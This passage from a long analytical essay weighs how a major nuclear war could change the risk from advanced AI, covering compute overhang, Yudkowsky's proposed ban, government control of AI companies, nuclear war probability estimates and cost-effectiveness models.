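McAleese also mentions that a long delay could let a generation of genetically enhanced people grow up and work on alignment. He thinks foresight and mathematical ability may help more with alignment than with building AI. However, the enhancement would need decades of advanced medical research, which a war would also interrupt.

### Whether AI would suddenly catch up

A pause may make AI more dangerous later if hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. When it ended, developers could make several years of progress very quickly, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the systems in between. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. McAleese adds that if computing became cheap enough during the delay, small groups with no money for safety staff could also build superintelligence.

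A nuclear war would leave less of a hardware overhang than a deliberate pause, because chip factories would stop and old chips would wear out. Compute would probably also grow more slowly afterwards, which would give safety researchers more time to study each new generation of models.

Recovery could be much more sudden if data centres survived but lost their electricity. If half of a country's AI chips sat unused for five years, most of them could be running again within months of engineers restoring the grid.

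Better algorithms could add to the jump. If researchers outside the war zone doubled the efficiency of training every three years, then after 20 years a given result would need about a hundredth as much compute. A project with a tenth of the pre-war compute could then do what would once have taken ten times the pre-war total. Survivors would also have access to saved model weights and know which methods had worked, so they might go straight to building systems more powerful than any from before the war.

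### Yudkowsky's ranking of AI and nuclear war

The best-known comparison between AI and nuclear war comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. In an essay for TIME in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every AI chip sold, limit the computing power used for training, lower that limit as algorithms improved, and if necessary destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

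Yudkowsky meant that states should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He explained two days later that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He didn't claim that a nuclear war would make AI safer or that anyone should want one, and he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan.

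Yudkowsky's ranking depends on his belief that AI built under conditions like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose an airstrike has a 50 per cent chance of permanently preventing a dangerous AI, and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 85 per cent of humanity, which is close to the worst of the Rutgers estimates. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if the AI had more than a 17 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above that threshold, while Ord's 10 per cent is below it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a strike, and the possibility that someone would rebuild the data centre would weaken it.

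Some people who responded misread him. Vice's headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accurately reflects his view that extinction by AI would be worse than a nuclear war, but it leaves out that he proposed risking a war to enforce a ban, not fighting one to delay AI.

Other critics called Yudkowsky's plan violent. He replied that every law and treaty relies on force, and that he was being honest about the harm his plan could cause. Some pointed out that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Iraq, however, couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. He also argued that clear warnings would make war less likely, since each side would know what the other would do. This seems right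 if the warnings are believable, but a government might not believe that another country would risk its own cities over a data centre.

Bostrom disagrees that building superintelligence means almost certain doom. He argues that everyone alive today will die if nobody builds it, and that even a badly misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He also warns that a ban could lead to conflict if countries accused each other of cheating.

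Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's ranking has little reason to hope for a nuclear war. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take more than 30 years of work. A large nuclear exchange would probably delay AGI by 3 to 25 years, and for many of those years safety research would lack the people and computers it needed. A nuclear winter might delay AGI for longer, but would leave even fewer people able to do the research.

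### Why nobody should welcome a catastrophe

Tomasik discussed possible benefits of catastrophes because he thought people should examine an argument even when they might dislike its conclusion. But he insisted that nobody should support a catastrophe, even if its long-term effects were good on balance, because so many people care about preventing disasters that working against those people would be uncooperative and unwise. He also thought people should oppose catastrophes whenever they could do so with little effort or money.

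Tomasik's reason is partly about getting along with others, which seems too mild a concern when billions of people could die. Those people have not agreed to die for someone else's theory about AI, and sacrificing them would be wrong under most moral traditions even if the theory were sound.

The uncertainty strengthens the case against a catastrophe, because a major nuclear war would certainly kill a great many people but could either raise or lower AI risk. With safety research at a tenth of its normal speed, the estimated benefit of a 20-year delay was about one percentage point. That estimate depended on a guess about the rate of progress that its author called very uncertain.

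There are also better ways than nuclear war to gain whatever benefits a delay might offer. Tomasik recommended working directly on international cooperation over AGI, which he thought was more clearly beneficial and received less funding than preventing catastrophes. A deliberate pause would give researchers extra time and leave their laboratories and models intact. Anyone who thinks the world needs that time should want to prevent a nuclear war, since it could kill the researchers and make a pause much harder to negotiate.

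## The institutions these claims take for granted

Most arguments about how a nuclear war would affect AI assume that somebody is in charge afterwards. Governments can't race each other, sign a treaty or enforce a pause unless they still exist and can make AI developers obey.

### Companies or governments

Tomasik's argument about wartime races depends on governments building AGI, or controlling whoever does. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he reasoned that the military would not ignore such a threat to national security, unless a project succeeded too quickly for it to react. He also thought fierce competition between companies could be dangerous.

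In late 2026 private companies build the leading systems, and most limits on them are voluntary. In September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They only "aim" to have an independent board committee check their compliance by that January date.

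But the government has been moving closer to the companies. The director of national intelligence runs its AI task force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Tucker reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc" (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). A Pentagon official on the task force has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls and other executive powers (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think this very likely on the current path (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

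Competing companies aren't necessarily safer than competing states. In the simplest version of the race model, eight companies with an enmity of 0.25 face the same risk of disaster as two states with an enmity of 1, because the risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of competitors. Funding matters more, because a major nuclear war would leave few investors or customers, and a large AI project would probably need a government to pay for it. The war could therefore make Tomasik's assumption true if a government survived.

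### How the United States could take over

The main American law for directing companies in an emergency is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes its three remaining parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fulfil them first. Title III lets the president subsidise production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. President Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it.

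In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers how Title I of the act could apply to an AI company. The government could put its orders for an existing model ahead of other customers' orders, as it regularly does for other products. It could also try to force a company to accept a new contract, or allocate the company's services on whatever conditions the president thought necessary. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

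A dispute in February 2026 nearly tested the government's powers under the Defense Production Act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act so that he could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without the company's contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government if it only wanted to remove those terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and a federal regulation normally lets companies refuse orders for things they don't supply.

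An industrial policy expert quoted in WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The administration apparently dropped the threat. It instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government, according to Lawfare.

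The government would have a stronger legal position in wartime. A section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president order anything a company usually produces or is "capable of" producing, so a company could not easily object that it had never sold the product. If the company refuses, the president can seize its plant and pay a fair rent, and whoever disobeys the order faces up to three years in prison. But the section covers plants, materials and military supplies and doesn't mention software, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to model weights.

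Courts have stopped a wartime president before. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. After a major nuclear war, there might be no court able to hear such a case, or the president might refuse to obey the ruling.

These powers are also better suited to expanding AI than to limiting it. A president who had agreed to limit training runs might use the allocation power to send chips and electricity elsewhere, but Congress wrote the Act to increase production, and nobody has tried to use it to divert resources from an AI company.

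### How China could take over

The Chinese government would need to change much less. Private companies must allow Communist Party branches, and 73 per cent of private firms had one at the end of 2017, according to official figures. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian equipment and buildings.

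Chinese leaders can also act against companies in peacetime. In November 2020 regulators halted the listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. A Chinese AI company that challenged a military contract in court would have little chance of winning.

Although the Chinese government has control over the country's AI companies, they still compete with each other and choose many of their own research projects. A war could end that independence quickly, especially if chips were scarce and the government decided who received them.

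### What outsiders could still see

| Kind of takeover | What the government gets | What outsiders could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders in the United States | Existing models, ahead of other customers | About as much as before |
| Forced contracts or retraining in the United States | Models without the company's own limits | Some details, if the company sues |
| Seizure in the United States | Data centres, and possibly the models | Very little, if officials classify the work |
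| Party and state direction in China | Whatever its leaders ask for | What the government lets companies publish |

Pressure that never becomes a formal order would be harder to see. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed a company's behaviour. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the likely basis for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk is a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from certain contracts without warning and with very little court review. Companies that depended on government money after a war would have even more reason to give in quietly.

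Secrecy would weaken the case that a delay makes AI safer. Independent researchers can find mistakes that a developer missed or hid, but a wartime government could easily shut them out. The White House accord would offer little protection, because it is voluntary and the auditors work for the companies. In China, outsiders learn about AI largely from published papers and open-weight models, and the government could stop new releases with an order. People could keep studying the models they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

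### Whether governments would survive

The United States has planned since the early Cold War to keep a government running after a nuclear attack. If the president dies, the vice-president takes over. Next in line are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the members of the cabinet. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. The government has bunkers at Mount Weather in Virginia and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, and aircraft from which leaders can command the armed forces. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, about 100 senior officials took turns living and working at secret sites for months.

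Much of the planning is secret. Officials keep draft emergency orders ready for a president to sign and have not published any of the current ones. Declassified papers describe early versions that would have allowed censorship and the detention of people the government thought dangerous.

Congress is one of the weak points because only an election can fill an empty seat in the House of Representatives, though governors in most states can appoint temporary senators. A 2005 law calls for special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are vacant, which would be very difficult in a country without electricity. Until those elections, a small group of surviving members might pass national laws, and many people might not accept those laws as legitimate.

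Some emergency powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, expire unless Congress can meet to renew them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry date only from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The extension was part of a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Title 10 power to seize plants has no expiry date.

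The president's possible successors might also have too little warning to escape. Most of them work in Washington, which a missile from a nearby submarine could reach in about ten minutes. Those who got out might still be in danger. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones, can track targets that rely on moving or hiding, including groups of leaders. His evidence is partly an analogy with the driving data that American car insurers collect from phones, so it doesn't establish how well this would work in a war. But if he is right, plans to move leaders to secret places are less reliable than they used to be.

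Russia and China publish very little about their own plans. During the Cold War, Britain built an underground headquarters for about 4,000 people at Corsham, in the west of England, and planned for regional commissioners to govern if the central government could not.

A government could also survive in its bunker but control little of its country. From 1916 to 1928, foreign powers recognised a Chinese government in Beijing while regional commanders ruled most of the country. Such a government could sign an agreement on AI but not carry it out.

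Stuart Armstrong, quoted by Tomasik, is more hopeful. He points out that new governments have formed often in history while social chaos has been rare, and that many capable people would survive a nuclear war, for example in submarines. This is a good reason to expect governments, but they could be smaller than today's states and have different borders. Several weak governments might each hold a share of the old country's chips, with none having enough to build AGI.

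### AI companies without a central authority

An AI company relies on banks to pay its staff, courts to enforce its contracts and police to protect its buildings. If these institutions failed, control of a data centre would probably pass to whoever could guard it and supply its electricity, such as a state governor, a military commander or the operator of a nearby dam.

Model weights would be easier to take away. An employee could leave with a copy and offer it to any group with enough chips to run it. But companies encrypt their most valuable models, so a copy might be useless if everyone who could unlock it was dead or unreachable.

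Companies with staff and computers abroad might carry on there. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, the electronics company Philips moved its legal headquarters to Curaçao, and several of its leaders ran operations from the United States. But a foreign government might take over their local branch. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer and sold it, including its patents and trademarks.

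The collapse of the Soviet Union offers some reassurance about dangerous technology in a failing state. In 1991 about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, and others were in Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three countries had sent their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. The United States paid for much of the dismantling of missiles and bombers, and an international centre in Moscow funded civilian research by weapons scientists so they would not have to sell their skills elsewhere.

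Securing the Soviet nuclear arsenal was possible because the Soviet Union broke up without a large war, Russia kept control of the launch codes, and rich countries could afford to help. A major nuclear war would remove much of this. AI models are also harder to keep track of than warheads, which could be counted. Someone who steals a model takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so its owner might never notice.

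### Whether emergency rule would end

The world wars offer some reason to expect governments to give up their emergency powers. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. It ran the telephone system for only a year. Britain postponed general elections during the Second World War but held one in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and Winston Churchill lost. American federal spending fell from its wartime peak to below 12 per cent of output by 1948, close to its level in 1940.

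Other wartime powers lasted much longer. The United States still prosecutes people who leak secrets under the Espionage Act of 1917. Britons had to carry identity cards until 1952, nearly seven years after the Second World War. The Defense Production Act is still in force more than 70 years after the Korean War, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service.

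Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how this wartime law became a general tool of presidential economic policy. Biden used it to speed up baby formula production in 2022. In October 2026 Trump invoked it to support oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Regular renewal votes have not stopped the law from spreading to new uses, although it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years.

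The closest precedent for a lasting government takeover of a technology is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission, which owned nearly all the facilities that produced material for bombs. The Act also restricted information about making atomic weapons and producing nuclear fuel, no matter who had discovered it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors, but the special secrecy rules remain.

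Secrecy harmed both allies and the public. The 1946 law cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear programme injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, the commission told officials to keep secret any human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Many details came out only in the 1990s.

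A similar law for AI could hide dangerous mistakes and turn allies into competitors. It would be harder to enforce because so much AI research is already public, but a government could still keep its newest models and training methods secret.

War can strengthen or weaken democracy, according to a 2009 review of the evidence by the political scientist Ronald Krebs. Leaders who need a whole population to fight may give more people the vote, but they may also gain power and suppress criticism. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. Some of that difference may come from the crises themselves, and few of those were nearly as severe as a nuclear war.

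Emergency rule seems most likely to last when the danger never clearly ends. Taiwan's government declared martial law in 1949, while it was losing a civil war to the Communists, and kept it until 1987. After the Korean War, American federal spending never returned to its 1948 level. If two rivals survived a nuclear war with some of their missiles left, both would have an excuse to keep emergency powers for decades.

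The length of emergency rule matters because AGI might arrive before it ends. If, on average, AGI takes 20 years and emergency rule lasts 7, the formula used for political recovery gives a 26 per cent chance that AGI comes first. If emergency rule lasts 38 years, as it did in Taiwan, the chance is 66 per cent.

### Rivals, chips and an international body

People who fear a post-war race assume that at least two powers could still compete. Estimates of the delay to advanced AI depend on chipmaking remaining in a few places, because survivors could recover sooner if many countries made chips. After a long collapse, several regions might restart chipmaking with older, simpler designs, which would give inspectors many more factories to watch.

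An agreement between recent enemies would be much easier to monitor if both trusted some international body. The United Nations has its headquarters in New York, a likely target, and any great powers that fought would probably be permanent members of the Security Council, able to veto its decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna has experienced inspectors and might survive, but it has no authority over AI. An organisation can also survive without remaining useful. In 1940 the League of Nations moved some of its economists to Princeton, where they continued their research, but the League had no influence on the war, and its members dissolved it in 1946.

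Several of these assumptions could fail together. If central governments collapsed, there might be no rivals able to race and nobody to give an international body its authority.

| Assumption | Claim that depends on it | How the claim changes if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| States steer AI | War makes governments race for AGI | Companies may slow down as they lose investors and customers, and a treaty works only if governments can make them obey |
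| Governments survive | The surviving powers either race or negotiate | AGI probably takes longer, and local groups may hold chips and weights that nobody can track |
| Emergency powers lapse | A long delay gives politics time to recover before AGI | A long delay gives less protection against lock-in, because emergency rule may still be in place |
| At least two rivals remain | Hostility after the war leads to careless racing | A lone power has less reason to skip precautions, but nobody outside can stop it from making its rule permanent |
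| Chipmaking stays concentrated | Losing a few sites delays AGI for years, and inspectors can count new chips | The delay is shorter, and secret production is harder to detect |
| A trusted international body exists | Former enemies could verify a limit on AI | They can make only promises that each can check for itself, unless a stronger power enforces the limit |

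## Weighing the indirect effects against the direct harms

Comparing a major nuclear war's effects on AI with its direct harms requires estimating how likely such a war is before AGI and how much it would change the risk from AI.

### How likely a major nuclear war is

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley) collects several estimates and adds its own. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses two more. The table shows them all converted to a yearly chance.

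| Whose estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war (about 3% in a century) | 0.03% |
| Toby Ord | Full-scale nuclear war (about 5% in a century) | 0.05% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Thermonuclear war before 2070 (11%) | 0.26% |
| Luisa Rodriguez | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.38% |
| Martin Hellman, 2008 | The same, starting from a crisis like the one over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
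| Anders Sandberg | Full-scale war between the United States and Russia | 0.7% |
| David Denkenberger | The same, but only if one side wrongly believes it is under attack | 0.76% |

The highest figure is nearly 40 times the lowest, which is the bottom of Hellman's range. Different definitions explain part of the gap. Metaculus, for example, would count a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 weapons of at least 10 kilotons on the other's territory. But Denkenberger's estimate is the highest even though it covers only one way for a war to start and leaves out China.

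We can't determine the yearly risk of a major nuclear war from the fact that none has happened since 1945. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 98 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.03 per cent, and still 54 per cent if it were 0.76 per cent.

The risk also changes from year to year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gathered forecasts from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 1.6 per cent chance that a nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within 12 months, while the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17 per cent. Even the lower figure roughly equals the risk that Ord's estimate implies over 30 ordinary years. The newest estimate in the table dates from 2025, before New START lapsed, so none of the estimates reflects the events of 2026.

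Estimates for any war between great powers, nuclear or not, are much higher. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of one before 2050 at about one in three. It starts from the rate over the last 500 years, about two per century, and then allows for the possibility that nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy have made these wars rarer. Nobody knows how many of them would turn into large nuclear exchanges.

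The calculations below use 0.5 per cent a year for a major nuclear war, which matches Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10 per cent over 20 years. That rate is closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

### Whether the war would come before AGI

A war can delay AGI only if it happens first. The formula for the race between AGI and political recovery works here too. If the constant yearly chance is *h* for a major nuclear war and *g* for AGI, the chance that the war comes first is:

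*h* / (*h* + *g*)

If *h* is 0.5 per cent and *g* is 10 per cent, which means an average wait of ten years for AGI, the chance is 0.005 / 0.105, or about 4.8 per cent.

| Yearly chance of war | AGI in 3 years on average | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.38% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 11% |
| 0.76% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 16% |

Anyone who expects AGI within a few years should therefore think a nuclear war will probably not affect when it arrives. A war after that could still change who controls AGI and under what rules, but that problem differs from those survivors would face without AGI.

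The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the two chances are unrelated, since governments might fight because AGI is close. Shulman and Thornley mention the possibility that most nuclear risk comes from future technologies that make states doubt they could retaliate, and 80,000 Hours thinks competition over AI may make war more likely.

Suppose the final period before AGI carries an extra 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, whenever AGI arrives. With an average wait of ten years, the chance that war comes first rises from 4.8 to 9.5 per cent. With an average wait of three years, it rises from 1.5 to 6.4 per cent. A shorter wait reduces the ordinary risk of war because there are fewer years in which war can happen, but it does not reduce the extra risk in the final period. The 5 per cent figure is made up, but if the true figure is close to it, most of the nuclear risk before an early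 AGI comes from the AI race.

### What Clare's model leaves out

Stephen Clare's 2022 model, posted under the username poppinfresh, is the most detailed attempt to trace how great-power war could lead to an existential catastrophe. He estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. More than 99 per cent of that risk came from future weapons, meaning new military technologies that would increase destructive power at least as much as the hydrogen bomb did.

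Clare multiplied the chances that somebody develops such weapons, that somebody uses them or sets them off by accident, and that this causes an existential catastrophe. He did this for a century with a great-power war and for a century without one.

| Step | With a great-power war | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody develops the weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| They are deployed | 30–70% | 5–30% |
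| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% | 0.1–15% |

He put the chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100 at about 35 per cent. Multiplying that by 60, 50 and 7 per cent from the first column gives about 0.7 per cent. Multiplying the remaining 65 per cent by 60, 15 and 4 per cent from the second column gives about 0.2 per cent. The total is close to the bottom of his range. On these numbers, ruling out great-power war would still leave about a third of the danger, because militaries can have accidents in peacetime.

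Existing nuclear weapons contribute very little in the model. Rodriguez estimated an 11 per cent chance that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare lowered this to perhaps 5 per cent because scientists dispute the smoke estimates. Even a severe winter would probably leave survivors. Clare also estimated that, if a war happens, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a permanent victory by one power, and the same chance of a second disaster that destroys the weakened world.

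Clare's model leaves out a war's effects on cooperation, so it can't support the conclusion that they hardly matter. He argued that international tension makes it harder for countries to manage shared dangers and pushes them to develop risky technology faster, but he was too uncertain about this for a model to be useful. He thought tension might also help in some ways, since rivals may develop better defences and are less likely to all make the same mistake. The 99 per cent is a share of only the effects he put numbers on.

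The missing effect could easily be as large as everything he included. If hostility between great powers raised the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 11 per cent, that one percentage point would equal the lower end of his total. Nobody has measured the true change, which could be one point, a tenth of a point or negative.

Clare says several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it has no feedback loops, such as new weapons making rivals more hostile, and that it leaves out smaller states that could start a war or build weapons of their own. He agreed that it doesn't capture everything.

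### Emergency food and AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues made the only detailed comparison between preparing for a nuclear winter and making AGI safe. They looked at resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight. These include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Research and planning before a war could make it possible to produce these foods quickly afterwards.

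They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the answer could vary. One of the model's two versions took several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
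|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war, averaged over future years | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if the war happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four averages gives an estimate that preparing for nuclear war saves about 1.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential in the survey version and about 0.5 per cent in Sandberg's version. Either would be exceptionally good value for less than $100 million.

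The AI side of the model is based on a roughly 5 per cent chance that AGI ruins the future. It also includes the assumptions that there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems exist, that each will cost $6 million over a career, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. On these assumptions, the probability that the last dollar of the first $100 million spent on resilient foods does more good than an extra dollar spent on AGI safety is 84 per cent in the survey version and 93 per cent in Sandberg's.

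The most important input is the loss of long-term potential, and the two estimates of it differ sixfold. The higher one, 42 per cent, comes from a survey sent to 32 researchers, of whom a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors. One reason the paper gives for expecting such a loss is that AGI could lock in values made worse by the war. Respondents may therefore have counted some of the war's effects on AI, but there is no way to tell how much of the 42 per cent comes from those effects.

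Much of the benefit in the survey version also comes from smaller disasters that destroy about a tenth of world food production, such as simultaneous droughts or a regional nuclear war. The survey version puts their chance at 3 per cent each year and the resulting loss of humanity's long-term potential at 13 per cent. Using the same 20 years and 30 per cent, these disasters contribute about 2.3 per cent to the total, more than full-scale war between great powers does. Sandberg thought the long-term loss from such disasters was only 0.03 per cent, which makes their contribution negligible.

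The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked three people to evaluate the paper. The harshest evaluator was Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst. In *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* (2023), he objected that the main result only compares resilient foods with AI safety, so even a mediocre food project will look good if the estimate for AI safety is poor. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing. He also found it absurd that $86 million could prevent about 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, since people would still have to produce and distribute the food in a ruined economy.

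In replies that appear alongside the preprint of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, the authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also said they had compared resilient foods with AGI safety to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AGI safety.

Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist, asked in *Evaluation 2* (2023) whether anything might influence both halves of the model. The authors answered that many things could, such as the number of chip factories destroyed in a nuclear war. They had treated the two risks as independent because modelling the links would have taken too much space. The comparison therefore leaves out the effects that matter most for AI after a war.

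Short AGI timelines would weaken the case for resilient foods. According to the paper, the preparations would stop being useful once AGI arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide better ways to make food. Simply adding up the yearly risks over Sandberg's 75 years gives about a 37 per cent chance that the preparations are needed. If AGI arrives in ten years on average, the chance that a war comes first is 4.8 per cent, and the benefit falls to about an eighth. But work on AGI safety would also have less time to produce results, so the ranking of the two might not change.

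In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues considered plans for coping without a power grid. They were 50 to 88 per cent confident that spending about $40 million on such plans would do more good than spending it on AGI safety. They still thought AGI safety was the more important problem and deserved more money in total. A small, neglected project can be the best use of the next few million dollars even when a larger problem should get most of the budget.

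### One comparison in full

Suppose 8 billion people are alive and a major nuclear war would kill 2 billion, which is far more than the explosions alone would kill and far fewer than in the worst famine estimates. Ord puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war in a century at 5 per cent and the risk of an existential catastrophe from such a war in the same period at 0.1 per cent. These figures imply that a full-scale war has about a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if there is no war, and that a war changes this by *Δ* percentage points. *Δ* is positive if hostility and haste make AI more dangerous, and negative if the delay makes it safer.

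Without the war, AI kills 0.8 billion people on average. With the war, 2 billion people die first. The 2 per cent risk of extinction adds 0.12 billion deaths among the survivors, and AI threatens the 5.88 billion who remain. The extra deaths caused by the war, in billions, are:

2 + 0.12 + 5.88 × (10% + *Δ*) − 0.8

The second column of the table gives the result. The other columns show how much the war changes the total risk of an existential catastrophe, first with Ord's direct risk of 2 per cent and then with one of 0.1 per cent, which is closer to Rodriguez's view.

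| Change in AI risk (*Δ*) | Extra deaths among people now alive | Change in existential risk, if the direct risk is 2% | If the direct risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 1.6 billion | −3.1 points | −4.9 points |
| −2 points | 1.8 billion | −0.2 points | −1.9 points |
| 0 | 1.9 billion | +1.8 points | +0.1 points |
| +2 points | 2.0 billion | +3.8 points | +2.1 points |
| +5 points | 2.2 billion | +6.7 points | +5.1 points |
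| +10 points | 2.5 billion | +11.6 points | +10.1 points |

For people now alive, the direct deaths outweigh any reduction in AI risk in every row of the table. Even a war that removed all 10 points of AI risk would cause 1.3 billion more deaths than it prevented. The war would prevent more deaths than it caused only if AI risk were much higher to begin with. If the risk without a war were 50 per cent, for example, the war would have to cut it by more than about 18 points. The earlier estimates of what safety research could achieve in a ruined world give little reason to expect a cut that large.

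The existential risk columns are far more sensitive to *Δ*. With a direct risk of 2 per cent, the effect on AI outweighs the direct risk when *Δ* is above about 1.8 points, and a cut in AI risk of about the same size cancels the direct risk. With a direct risk of 0.1 per cent, a change of only a tenth of a point is enough to do either. Nobody can rule out changes of these sizes, so either effect could be the larger, and even the sign of *Δ* is uncertain.

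How to combine the columns depends on how much worse an existential catastrophe is than the deaths it causes. Suppose it is *K* times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. The 2 billion direct deaths are a quarter of the world's population, so a change in AI risk matters as much as those deaths when it reaches roughly 25 / *K* percentage points. That is 25 points if *K* is 1, 2.5 points if *K* is 10, and 0.25 points if *K* is 100. People who agree about what a war would do may still disagree about whether AI or the direct harms matter more, because they value future generations differently.

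### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle that disagreement. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

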